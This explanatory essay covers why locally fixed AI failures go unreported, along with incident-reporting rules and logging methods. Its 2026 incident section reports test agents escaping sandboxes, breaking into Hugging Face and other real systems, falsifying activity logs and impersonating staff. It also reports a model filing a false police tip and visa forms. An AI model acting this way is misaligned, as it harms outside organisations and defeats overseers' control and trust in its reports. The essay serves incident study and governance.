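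Some users do report failures to the developer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied 705 failures that users posted on the public issue trackers of three families of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Crashes made up 61.1% of the failures and wrong or poor output 33.9%. The most common causes were faults in the user's software or hardware environment (45.7%), such as incompatible libraries, and mistakes in settings or usage (25.4%). Defects in the code of the models or the software around them caused only 14.3%.

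Crashes may dominate partly because users can't get around them. Someone whose program won't start needs help, while someone who gets a bad answer can try again. Similarly, Tucker's nurses wrote more suggestions about supplies that were hard to fetch. But the researchers found candidate posts by searching for words such as "crash", "error" and "exception", which favours crashes. They also removed linked duplicates, so the total doesn't show how many people reported the same fault.

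Neither Yu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues have a category for failures caused by something a model learned badly in training, the category that would best fit a dropped negation. Such flaws may be rare among reported failures, or people may not report them. They are also hard to confirm from a single post, and Yu and colleagues kept only posts in which they could confirm a failure.

Reports can lead to changes in a model, though. Yu and colleagues describe a 2025 release, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, that addressed problems users had reported, such as unexpected mixing of languages.

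Clinicians who use AI scribes describe many corrections that may never become reports. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026) analyses Reddit discussions, including one contributor's complaint that a scribe called DAX often confused male and female patients. The contributor had to review the entire note to correct "he" and "she". The researchers couldn't verify the account, and posting on Reddit doesn't guarantee that the supplier heard about the problem.

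The pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* shows how hard it is to get descriptions of errors even from volunteers. The hospital asked each of 31 doctors to rate 20 drafts and sent regular reminders. A rating took a median of 38 seconds, but the doctors completed only 356 of the 620 requested. They judged that 19 of those drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At the same rate, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have contained such an error. This projection is rough because the doctors who did most of the rating may not have been typical.

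Even simple observations can be informative when pooled. When Blease and colleagues asked general practitioners where their AI scribes made more errors, 38% named consultations with several people in the room, 35% named complex medical histories and 31% named patients whose first language wasn't English. A supplier could test its product on those cases.

Researchers often fail to collect this information too. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026) reviewed 11 studies of systems that advise clinicians. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the advice or overrode it, and only three reported errors or malfunctions.

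### Reports about AI medical devices

For medical devices, reporting is partly a legal duty. American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, analysed 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Most of these devices were not language models. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. (The paper also attributes more than 98% to fewer than five devices, but this doesn't fit its own table, in which the top four product types account for 82%.)

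Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that those two products were the worst, since their makers may have reported more diligently. The reports also left out much of what an investigator would need. None gave the event's location, and 32% had no date.

A hypothetical case in the paper closely resembles fixing a failure and forgetting it. Doctors in a triage unit ignore an AI tool because they find it unhelpful. No patient is harmed and nothing malfunctions in the usual sense, so neither the doctors nor the manufacturer has a reason to file a report. The tool stays on sale, and other hospitals may discover the same problem for themselves.

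In another of their examples, a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. No individual prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Only someone who sees all the results together can tell that the device exaggerates the risk. Even conscientious reporters would miss this flaw if they reported only single events, so the pooled data has to include ordinary outcomes as well as apparent failures.

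Manufacturers sometimes recall a device even when no public report of a problem can be found. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for American reports and European safety notices about 903 devices and found neither for 826 of them. Manufacturers recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 of those 826. They may have learned of the problems through their own testing or through complaints that never became public reports. The search, which matched the names of devices and manufacturers, may also have missed some reports.

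Of the devices with at least one report or notice, 27% were on the recall list, compared with 2.7% of those with none. This comparison is partly circular as evidence that the reports are useful warnings. A European safety notice announces a corrective action, so it may result from the same decision as the recall. A count of recalls also leaves out undiscovered flaws.

### When different models make the same mistake

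A deployer that changes supplier to escape a flaw assumes that the new model doesn't share it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

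Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But models from the same company also agreed more often, by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. More accurate models agreed more too, even when they came from different companies. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection. A deployer that switched from one of these two models to the other would have seen almost exactly the same mistakes.

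*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation *r*, the average of their forecasts is worth as much as that of

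n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. Surprising events push everyone's forecasts wrong in the same direction, which explains some of the correlation, but that applies to people as well.

These experiments used models that are now old, and neither tested whether two models drop the same negation from a summary. Models may be less likely to share occasional slips than gaps in knowledge. The results make it plausible that a flaw affects more than one developer's customers, but they do not show how often that happens.

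If it does happen, reports that go only to each deployer's own supplier lose much of their value. Suppose the 200 deployers in the worked example are split equally among four developers whose models all drop negations at the same rate. With 95% of failures fixed and 7% of fixes reported, each developer waits an average of 22 months for its own five reports, and about 11 harms occur across the four groups. If the developers pooled their reports and all acted on the fifth, the figures would return to the original 5.5 months and 2.7 harms.

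Having a second model check the first is a common local fix, but it also works less well when the models make similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A deployer that counts the errors such a checker flags will underestimate how often the first model fails, because the checker misses the errors both models make.

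Different models can also fail from the same cause outside the models themselves. Faults in the user's environment or settings caused 74% of the reported failures for Llama, 73% for Qwen and 58% for DeepSeek. For many of these, the maintainer of a common software library would be the one able to remove the cause, so a model developer who received a report would need to forward it.

### The missing measurement

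None of these studies measures what share of locally fixed failures reaches the model's developer, and perhaps no published study does. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) identifies a wider gap in healthcare AI research, which has documented many hazards but rarely traced them from the model's output through the clinician's response to the outcome.

Comparing AI drafts with the final versions would show which errors people had corrected. To measure the share of these errors that were reported, researchers would then have to ask the supplier and the developer which ones they had heard about. The pilot with 31 doctors had some of the data for the comparison, but because of technical problems, the vendor supplied editing figures for only 960 individual notes.

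Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a correction reaching the developer. In that pilot, the vendor could detect edits without any doctor reporting them. Most corrections may therefore already reach the vendor if a changed word counts, though not necessarily the company that trained the underlying model. The share may be well below the 7% observed among nurses if a correction counts only when it comes with a description that someone could investigate.

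## The AI incidents of 2026 and the reporting rules they tested

In 2026 several companies published detailed accounts of failures that took days or months to reach people who could act on them. Most involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers, and most happened during the developers' own tests. In those tests the developer was also the user and had records of what the model did. If news of a failure travels slowly even then, it probably takes even longer to get from a hospital ward to the company that trained the model.

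### The agents that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products and ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that the models were looking for answers to the test.

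The first signs came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using the message board, but those on call decided not to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access, and within days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

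The July repair restored the server and closed the known gaps, but it didn't change the model's tendency to look for ways around restrictions. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board. The team that saw the board in May, the staff who answered the June alarm and the people who rebuilt the server all worked for the same company, but nobody put their observations together in time.

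OpenAI did pass on part of what it had learned, telling the maker of the server software by 8 July about a vulnerability the agents had used. The software industry has long-established routines for reporting such flaws to whoever can fix them. The model's behaviour was the more important problem, but it didn't fit those routines.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, and the next day its investigators connected the agents to the announced breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for a week. Hugging Face's announcement probably helped, because it gave the investigators an account to compare with their own records. If Hugging Face had fixed the problem and said nothing, OpenAI would have had to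 work out from its own records where the agents had been.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and published a technical report in August. It also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune gives 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or repairs had worked. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why three warnings didn't stop them.

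### What other developers found once they looked

OpenAI's disclosure gave other developers something specific to search for. Anthropic started checking its own security tests two days later, on 23 July, and by the next day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed were involved, or about one in 23,500. That is close to the rate of the dropped negation in the worked example, and someone reading a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed all six.

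The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. In one incident, a model published harmful code in a public software library. The library's security system removed the code after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it. The removal was a good local fix, but Anthropic didn't know its model was responsible until it read its own transcripts.

The first search also left out some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident, which had happened in January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across them in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate check of recent tests, which found that models had made use of several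 misconfigured sandboxes without compromising anything outside them. Outsiders know of these near misses only because the company chose to publish them.

Anthropic's speed in finding the first three incidents did not reassure members of Congress. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, they wrote that they saw no indication in the company's answers that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic admits that it could have reviewed its transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. It had the evidence for months but had no reason to search for this particular problem.

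Meta also disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe a wave of similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI to another case in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. But this list depends on who looked for incidents and published what they found. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned in July that other developers' silence didn't mean they had no such incidents.

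Similar incidents can have different causes. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment. Anthropic's models had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic therefore regards its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a defect in the models, except for some of the behaviour, such as one model continuing to attack after recognising that its target was real. Fixing the cause at one company would not have fixed it at the other, but the second company could use the warning to check its records.

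### A false tip and 20 visa applications

In October Anthropic reported less dramatic failures on ordinary websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, none of which the department processed.

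In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and was not forwarded to detectives. Anthropic detected the submission in late September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

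The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. The company took about ten weeks to detect the incident and another week or two to tell the police. A strict reporting deadline that started when the company discovered the incident would have shortened only the second delay.

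Marking the tip as spam protected the detectives, but it also left the police with no reason to know about the tip. In the site's records, it would have looked like any other spam. But the site kept it, so the police could confirm Anthropic's account when they finally received it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the cases the company had found had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving American government agencies and notified each agency. The company calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's research did much the same when supplies were missing. Somebody could have repaired the broken practice page, but the model worked around it.

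Training can encourage agents to work around faults. Axios reports that in one of OpenAI's training runs, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. An agent that works around a fault can hide it, just as a person can. Developers could require agents to report obstacles they get past, though an agent that breaks other rules might also break this one.

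### An agreement to publish

The last case involved two small organisations outside the large developers. In October, Trajectory Labs, which tests AI systems, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to gain access to it, and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site. The agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site twice.

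As in OpenAI's case, a local fix blocked one route, but the behaviour continued by another. Both organisations published accounts on 13 November, within about six weeks of the tests. Trajectory's account included its own mistakes, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for such tests: prior consent, active monitoring and a full report afterwards.

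Neely thinks each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. This is plausible, but it depends on both sides knowing about the incident. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing, so they couldn't have pressured the company.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | Delay | How the affected organisation learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
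| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | From about 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | It noticed the intrusion itself |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | Up to about 3 months | Anthropic contacted it on 27 July (one of the three could not be reached) |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Anthropic notified it |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | About 10 weeks | Anthropic notified it on 7 October |

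The delay was shortest in the only case where the victim noticed and announced the problem. That case was also the most damaging of the four, so the delay may have been short more because the problem was conspicuous than because the victim announced it. Even so, the failures that did the least visible harm took the longest to find, as the model of unreported fixes would predict.

### What the rules require

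The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. This duty applies to high-risk AI systems, including many used in medicine or recruitment. A separate duty, in force since August 2025, covers the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, explains how to meet this second duty. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, with an initial report of these due within five days.

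California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) explains that the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the governor's emergency office. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts if it leads to death or injury, as does loss of control of a model. So does harm from a "catastrophic risk", broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The remaining category, which requires no actual harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

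New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of these incidents. In October, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It appointed an official to design a federal reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices the day after the task force's first formal meeting.

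| Rule | Near misses | Testing and internal use | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Mainly covers systems already on the market | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU code for general-purpose models | No | Covers the whole life of the model | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 to 15 for other incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Only certain deception by a model | Partly, with an exception for some evaluations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
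| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |
| US federal practices | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |

The federal practices come closest to covering what happened in 2026. Hoefer explains that they define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker who tricked the agent, because those call for different remedies.

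Under these definitions, OpenAI would have had something to report in May, when its agents first got onto the internet. But the practices are voluntary and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored the task force's demand for immediate disclosure.

Most countries have less than this. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

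Companies listed on American stock exchanges also have to disclose events that matter to investors. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) recommend that the Securities and Exchange Commission define which AI incidents are important enough to disclose, giving systematic model failures and major outages as examples. Such a rule could cover deployers as well as developers. But a flaw that wastes a few minutes a month at each of 200 deployers would not matter to any one deployer's investors, however much time the deployers lost in total.

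### Why Hugging Face fell below California's threshold

An official from the governor's emergency office testified at a California legislature hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far from catastrophic, which ruled out every category except deception.

The deception category is less clear. KQED describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The text Sidhu and colleagues quote is narrower and excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behaviour", which means deceiving the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, so a lawyer could argue that the exception didn't apply. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially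 increased catastrophic risk. That is a matter of judgement, and in effect the developer makes it first, because the state hears only about incidents the developer thinks qualify.

Lawmakers had considered a lower threshold. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that California weakened its hacking provision so that companies had to report hacking only when it caused physical harm. New York's bill at the time required a report even when serious harm was only possible. New York later adopted California's narrower definition.

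SB 53 does cover internal use in another way. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, developers must send the emergency office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The summaries are confidential, so other developers can't learn from them, and they cover possible failures rather than incidents that have occurred.

A wider reporting duty would not necessarily have prevented the breach. Suppose California had required a report within 15 days of an agent's first unauthorised access to the internet. If the 15 days had started in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw such access, the report would have been due in mid-June, about a month before the breach. If they had started with the security incident on 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July, after the breach was over. Even under New York's 72-hour deadline, a report of the July incident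 would not have been due until 8 July, as the agents were getting back onto the internet. Whether the duty helped would have depended on the May observation reaching someone who recognised it as reportable.

An earlier report from OpenAI could have helped other developers more. Anthropic needed only a day to find its first three incidents once it knew what to look for. A warning in June could have prompted the same search several weeks sooner, but only if the authority that received OpenAI's report had passed it on.

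### How a fix keeps a failure out of the law

Under a harm threshold, the duty to report a failure depends on its consequences, which a local fix changes. If a doctor restores the missing "not" before signing, no patient is injured, so the error is not legally an incident and nobody has to report it. This is true even though the model made the same error it would have made in a fatal case.

In the earlier example, the dropped negation occurs ten times a month across 200 deployers, and people fix 95% of the failures, leaving one harm every two months. If one in 20 harms is serious enough to legally require a report, the first required report would arrive after 40 months on average. By then, people would have fixed about 380 failures, none of them reportable. At that rate, five reports would take nearly 17 years.

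If the law also led to reports of 7% of the fixes, it would take about seven months to collect five reports. But the threshold excludes all reports of fixes.

Harm is still a reasonable basis for penalties. A hospital that catches an error deserves better treatment than one that lets it through, and a company that contains its agents quickly should benefit from doing so. But when the same threshold determines what must be reported, it also limits what others can learn. The false police tip and the 20 visa applications were evidence that models would submit forms on real websites without permission. Whether they harmed anyone depended on a spam filter and on how the State Department handled incomplete applications, and Anthropic controlled neither.

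### GovAI's recommendations and the case for narrower duties

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, proposes seven changes to the rules in the EU and US states. The right-hand column below matches each change to a 2026 incident.

| Recommendation | Incident it bears on |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May without entering Hugging Face |
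| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its source | Hugging Face announced its breach five days before OpenAI disclosed its role |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Anthropic found an incident from January because it still had the transcripts |
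| Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which limit the penalties for those who report | Companies risk lawsuits by describing their own mistakes |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | OpenAI's repair in July failed within days |

GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But EU rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. A report can therefore reach an authority without other developers learning from it, just as the lessons of United's near miss did not reach TWA's crew.

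One argument for narrower reporting duties is that an emergency office has little use for hundreds of reports of sandboxes that almost failed, and that reviewers who receive too many reports investigate fewer of them. California's emergency office told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to require a report whenever an AI company has a cybersecurity problem.

Anthropic's search suggests how many reports a near-miss rule could require. Its first scan flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a second scan by Claude narrowed these to the same four incidents. If a loosely worded rule had covered one in a thousand of the flagged transcripts, Anthropic alone would have had to file about 9,200 reports with the state. A definition based on agents overriding their operator's controls would cover far fewer, though people would argue about which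 controls count.

Wider reporting duties may also lead some companies to search less, because they would have to report whatever they found. No law required Anthropic to search its transcripts, and the search led to months of criticism. Hoefer warns that a candid report of what engineers knew and when is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang think New York's law already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. A duty to keep and search records would deal with part of this problem, because a company could not protect itself by remaining ignorant.

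In support of leaving the matter to private bodies, Neely points out that insurers paid for ship inspections and electrical testing long before governments regulated either, and expects AI regulation to grow out of voluntary reports. The 2026 disclosures partly support this, since nearly everything the public knows about these incidents comes from reports that no American law required. But the disclosures also depended heavily on chance, since Anthropic's search followed OpenAI's disclosure, which followed a breach that Hugging Face happened to notice and announce.

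This evidence most strongly supports GovAI's first two recommendations. The most useful warnings in 2026 were near misses during internal testing, and mandatory rules mostly exclude both near misses and internal testing. The case for more reliable tracing is weaker, because OpenAI identified its own agents within a day of starting to investigate. Several later incidents were harder to find because nobody was looking, and better tracing would not have changed that.

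Even these proposals would not cover the dropped negation, because it is an error in a document rather than an agent overriding its operator's controls, and the doctor who corrects it is not a developer. Matias and Zhang recommend extending incident reporting along the whole supply chain and making reports easier to submit, which would come closer to covering it. But a law requiring a report for every corrected sentence would be impossible to enforce. Any record of failures this small will have to come mainly from the software people use to correct them.

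## Recording a fix so that it can be counted

A doctor who types a missing "not" back into an AI-drafted note has already supplied most of what a report needs, because the difference between the draft and the corrected text shows what went wrong. If the software saves that difference with a few facts about the model and the task, fixing the failure also reports it. Somebody then has to group the saved correction with similar ones, work out whether the group is larger than it should be, and reproduce the failure in the model.

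### What the record should contain

A useful record of the dropped negation would contain the model and its version, the task (summarising a consultation), the failure (a negation missing from the treatment plan), the fix (the doctor restored it) and the potential harm (a patient restarts a blood thinner). Software can supply everything except the potential harm, which the doctor could rate with one click. Other local fixes can produce similar records. A deployer that adds a filter or rewrites a prompt could record the faulty outputs that led to the change. When a clinician overrides a system's advice, the software could store both the advice and the clinician's decision.

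Existing schemes cover some of this. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's scheme, which has 29 questions, seven of them mandatory, chosen from 88 collected from four earlier schemes. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for initial and follow-up reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, which its curators coded from published sources.

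| Item | Perset and colleagues (OECD) | Sidhu and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Optional | Required | Vendor and target system |
| Task | Optional | Intended use required, actual use optional | Type of system, such as a coding agent |
| Failure | Required | Description of what the system did | What triggered the event and what followed |
| Fix | Optional | No separate question | Remediation, if the source mentions it |
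| Harm | Required, with "hazard" as an option | Required | Whether anyone suffered real harm |
| Steps to reproduce | Optional | No question | Not listed |
| Number of uses | Only how widely the system is deployed, optional | Only the number of people affected, optional | Not available |

A report could answer the OECD's mandatory questions without including what a developer most needs: the model version, the fix and a way to reproduce the failure. The OECD wrote its framework mainly for policymakers, and it invites others to make more of the questions mandatory. Sidhu and colleagues' template covers versions better, and it lets people mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. But it requires people to select a type of harm, and someone who caught a bad draft in time would have to choose "other".

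The registry shows how much information is lost when nobody records it at the time. For 390 of the 487 events, the sources have no information on how the system's safeguards performed. It also contains very few near misses. Of the 92 failures that no attacker provoked, only five caused no real harm. Near misses are surely more common than that in practice, but people seldom publish reports of them.

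Incidents involving agents need a longer record. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe a customer-service agent that gives generic advice because the order system has limited its requests and it can't look up the person's past orders. Without a log of the failed lookup, an investigator might blame the model. Ezell and colleagues separate what a report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep and hand over if an investigator asks. The same division would also suit hospitals, which could send a short record and keep the patient's words in their own files.

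Apparently no published study has tested records generated by the act of correcting a language model's output. The pilot in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe came close, but its editing figures mixed changes of style with corrections of fact. Software could reduce this problem by showing a question about potential harm only when an edit changes a negation, a number or a drug name.

### How Microsoft sorted crashes

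Microsoft has dealt with an easier version of the grouping problem. Since 1999, its Windows Error Reporting system has collected crash reports, eventually from about a billion computers. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, Microsoft's account of the system's first ten years, distinguishes an error, a single event, from a bug, a flaw in the code that may cause many errors. The system sorts errors into "buckets". Ideally, each bucket would hold every error from one bug and no others.

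When a program crashes, the computer labels the crash with the name of the program, the component that failed and the exact position in that component's code. If the user agrees, the computer sends the label to Microsoft, usually with no other data. Microsoft's server adds one to the count of crashes with that label. If engineers need more detail, the server requests a small extract of the computer's memory the next time the error occurs, and a full copy if the extract isn't enough.

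The server then re-sorts the detailed reports with more than 500 rules. The most important rules rank the functions that were running at the time of the crash by how likely each is to have caused it. A function that copies memory ranks lowest, because it usually fails only when another function has given it bad data. Engineers hear about an unsolved bug once its bucket contains enough reports.

The sorting was far from perfect. In an internal preview of Office 2010, as many as 37% of reports may have been in the wrong bucket because the system had split single bugs across several buckets. In 2008, up to 14% of crashes in the core of Windows went into buckets that mixed different bugs. Microsoft could tolerate this because it had so many reports. If a bug with 30,000 reports is split among three buckets, each still looks serious, but a bug with five reports split the same way could go unnoticed.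 Mixed buckets also tend to correct themselves, because reports of the second bug keep arriving after engineers have fixed the first.

The results were good despite the errors. The 20 most common bugs in the Office preview produced 30% to 50% of all reports, and within three weeks the engineers had fixed bugs responsible for more than 22%. Across several products, a bug reported by the system was 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to be fixed as one reported by a person. Microsoft says this is because a computer can record what was happening inside the program, while a person can describe only the symptoms. But automatic reports also show how common a bug is, and engineers probably fix common bugs first, so better descriptions may explain only part of the difference.

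Counting helped even when the developer already knew about the flaw. In 2007 Microsoft noticed a rise in crashes on computers with a particular processor. The manufacturer had already found and documented the fault, but did not know how often it occurred until Microsoft showed it the figures. The manufacturer immediately released a fix, and within two days reports fell to 20% of their peak.

### Why AI failures are harder to match

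A crash happens at a particular place in the code, but a dropped negation doesn't, because the model runs the same code whether it keeps the "not" or loses it. If one dropped negation turns "no history of seizures" into "history of seizures" and another changes what a tenant agreed to, the two reports may have no words in common. Two failures that look identical can also have different causes. The model may have dropped the word, or it may have correctly summarised a faulty transcript after the speech-recognition software misheard the doctor.

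A model's output is also partly random. The same request may produce a bad summary once and a good one the next 99 times, so someone who repeats the request to investigate the failure may see nothing wrong.

The correction is the best available substitute for a position in the code. Software could label each correction with the task, the model version and the kind of change, such as "summary, version 4, negation restored". Like Microsoft's labels, these could be sent outside the hospital without any of the patient's words. The software would also label some edits that have nothing to do with the model, such as when a patient rings back to change an answer. A language model inside the hospital could filter out most of these by comparing the transcript, the draft and the final note. Nobody seems to have published how accurately a model does this with real corrections.

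Duplicates are a different problem. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate events and merged 115 that described an event already on the list. They looked for shared identifiers, sources, quotations and dates, and for similar titles. A curator checked every proposed match, which is practical for hundreds of records but not for millions.

A single source can also inflate a count. When malicious software made Windows computers crash repeatedly in 2007, one computer sent 27,000 reports. For AI failures, counting the deployers affected would be a useful check on the number of corrections.

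### Searching the developer's logs

Developers can also look for failures in their own records of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this without letting its analysts read the conversations. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software groups answers with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and another model checks the rest for private information. Analysts see only the summaries and counts.

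Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Finding topics is easier than finding mistakes, though. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and in 2026 let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR design studies with it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original tests didn't cover questions about the model's behaviour. If a question asks for a problem in every conversation, the model will find one. Clusters also differ between runs on the same data, so Anthropic advises against using them to measure how often something happens. A question with fixed answers, such as whether the user corrected a factual error, is better for counting.

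In its main account of these studies, Anthropic (2026) adds that the results depend on how researchers word their questions, and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results for Claude's users, who ask for different things.

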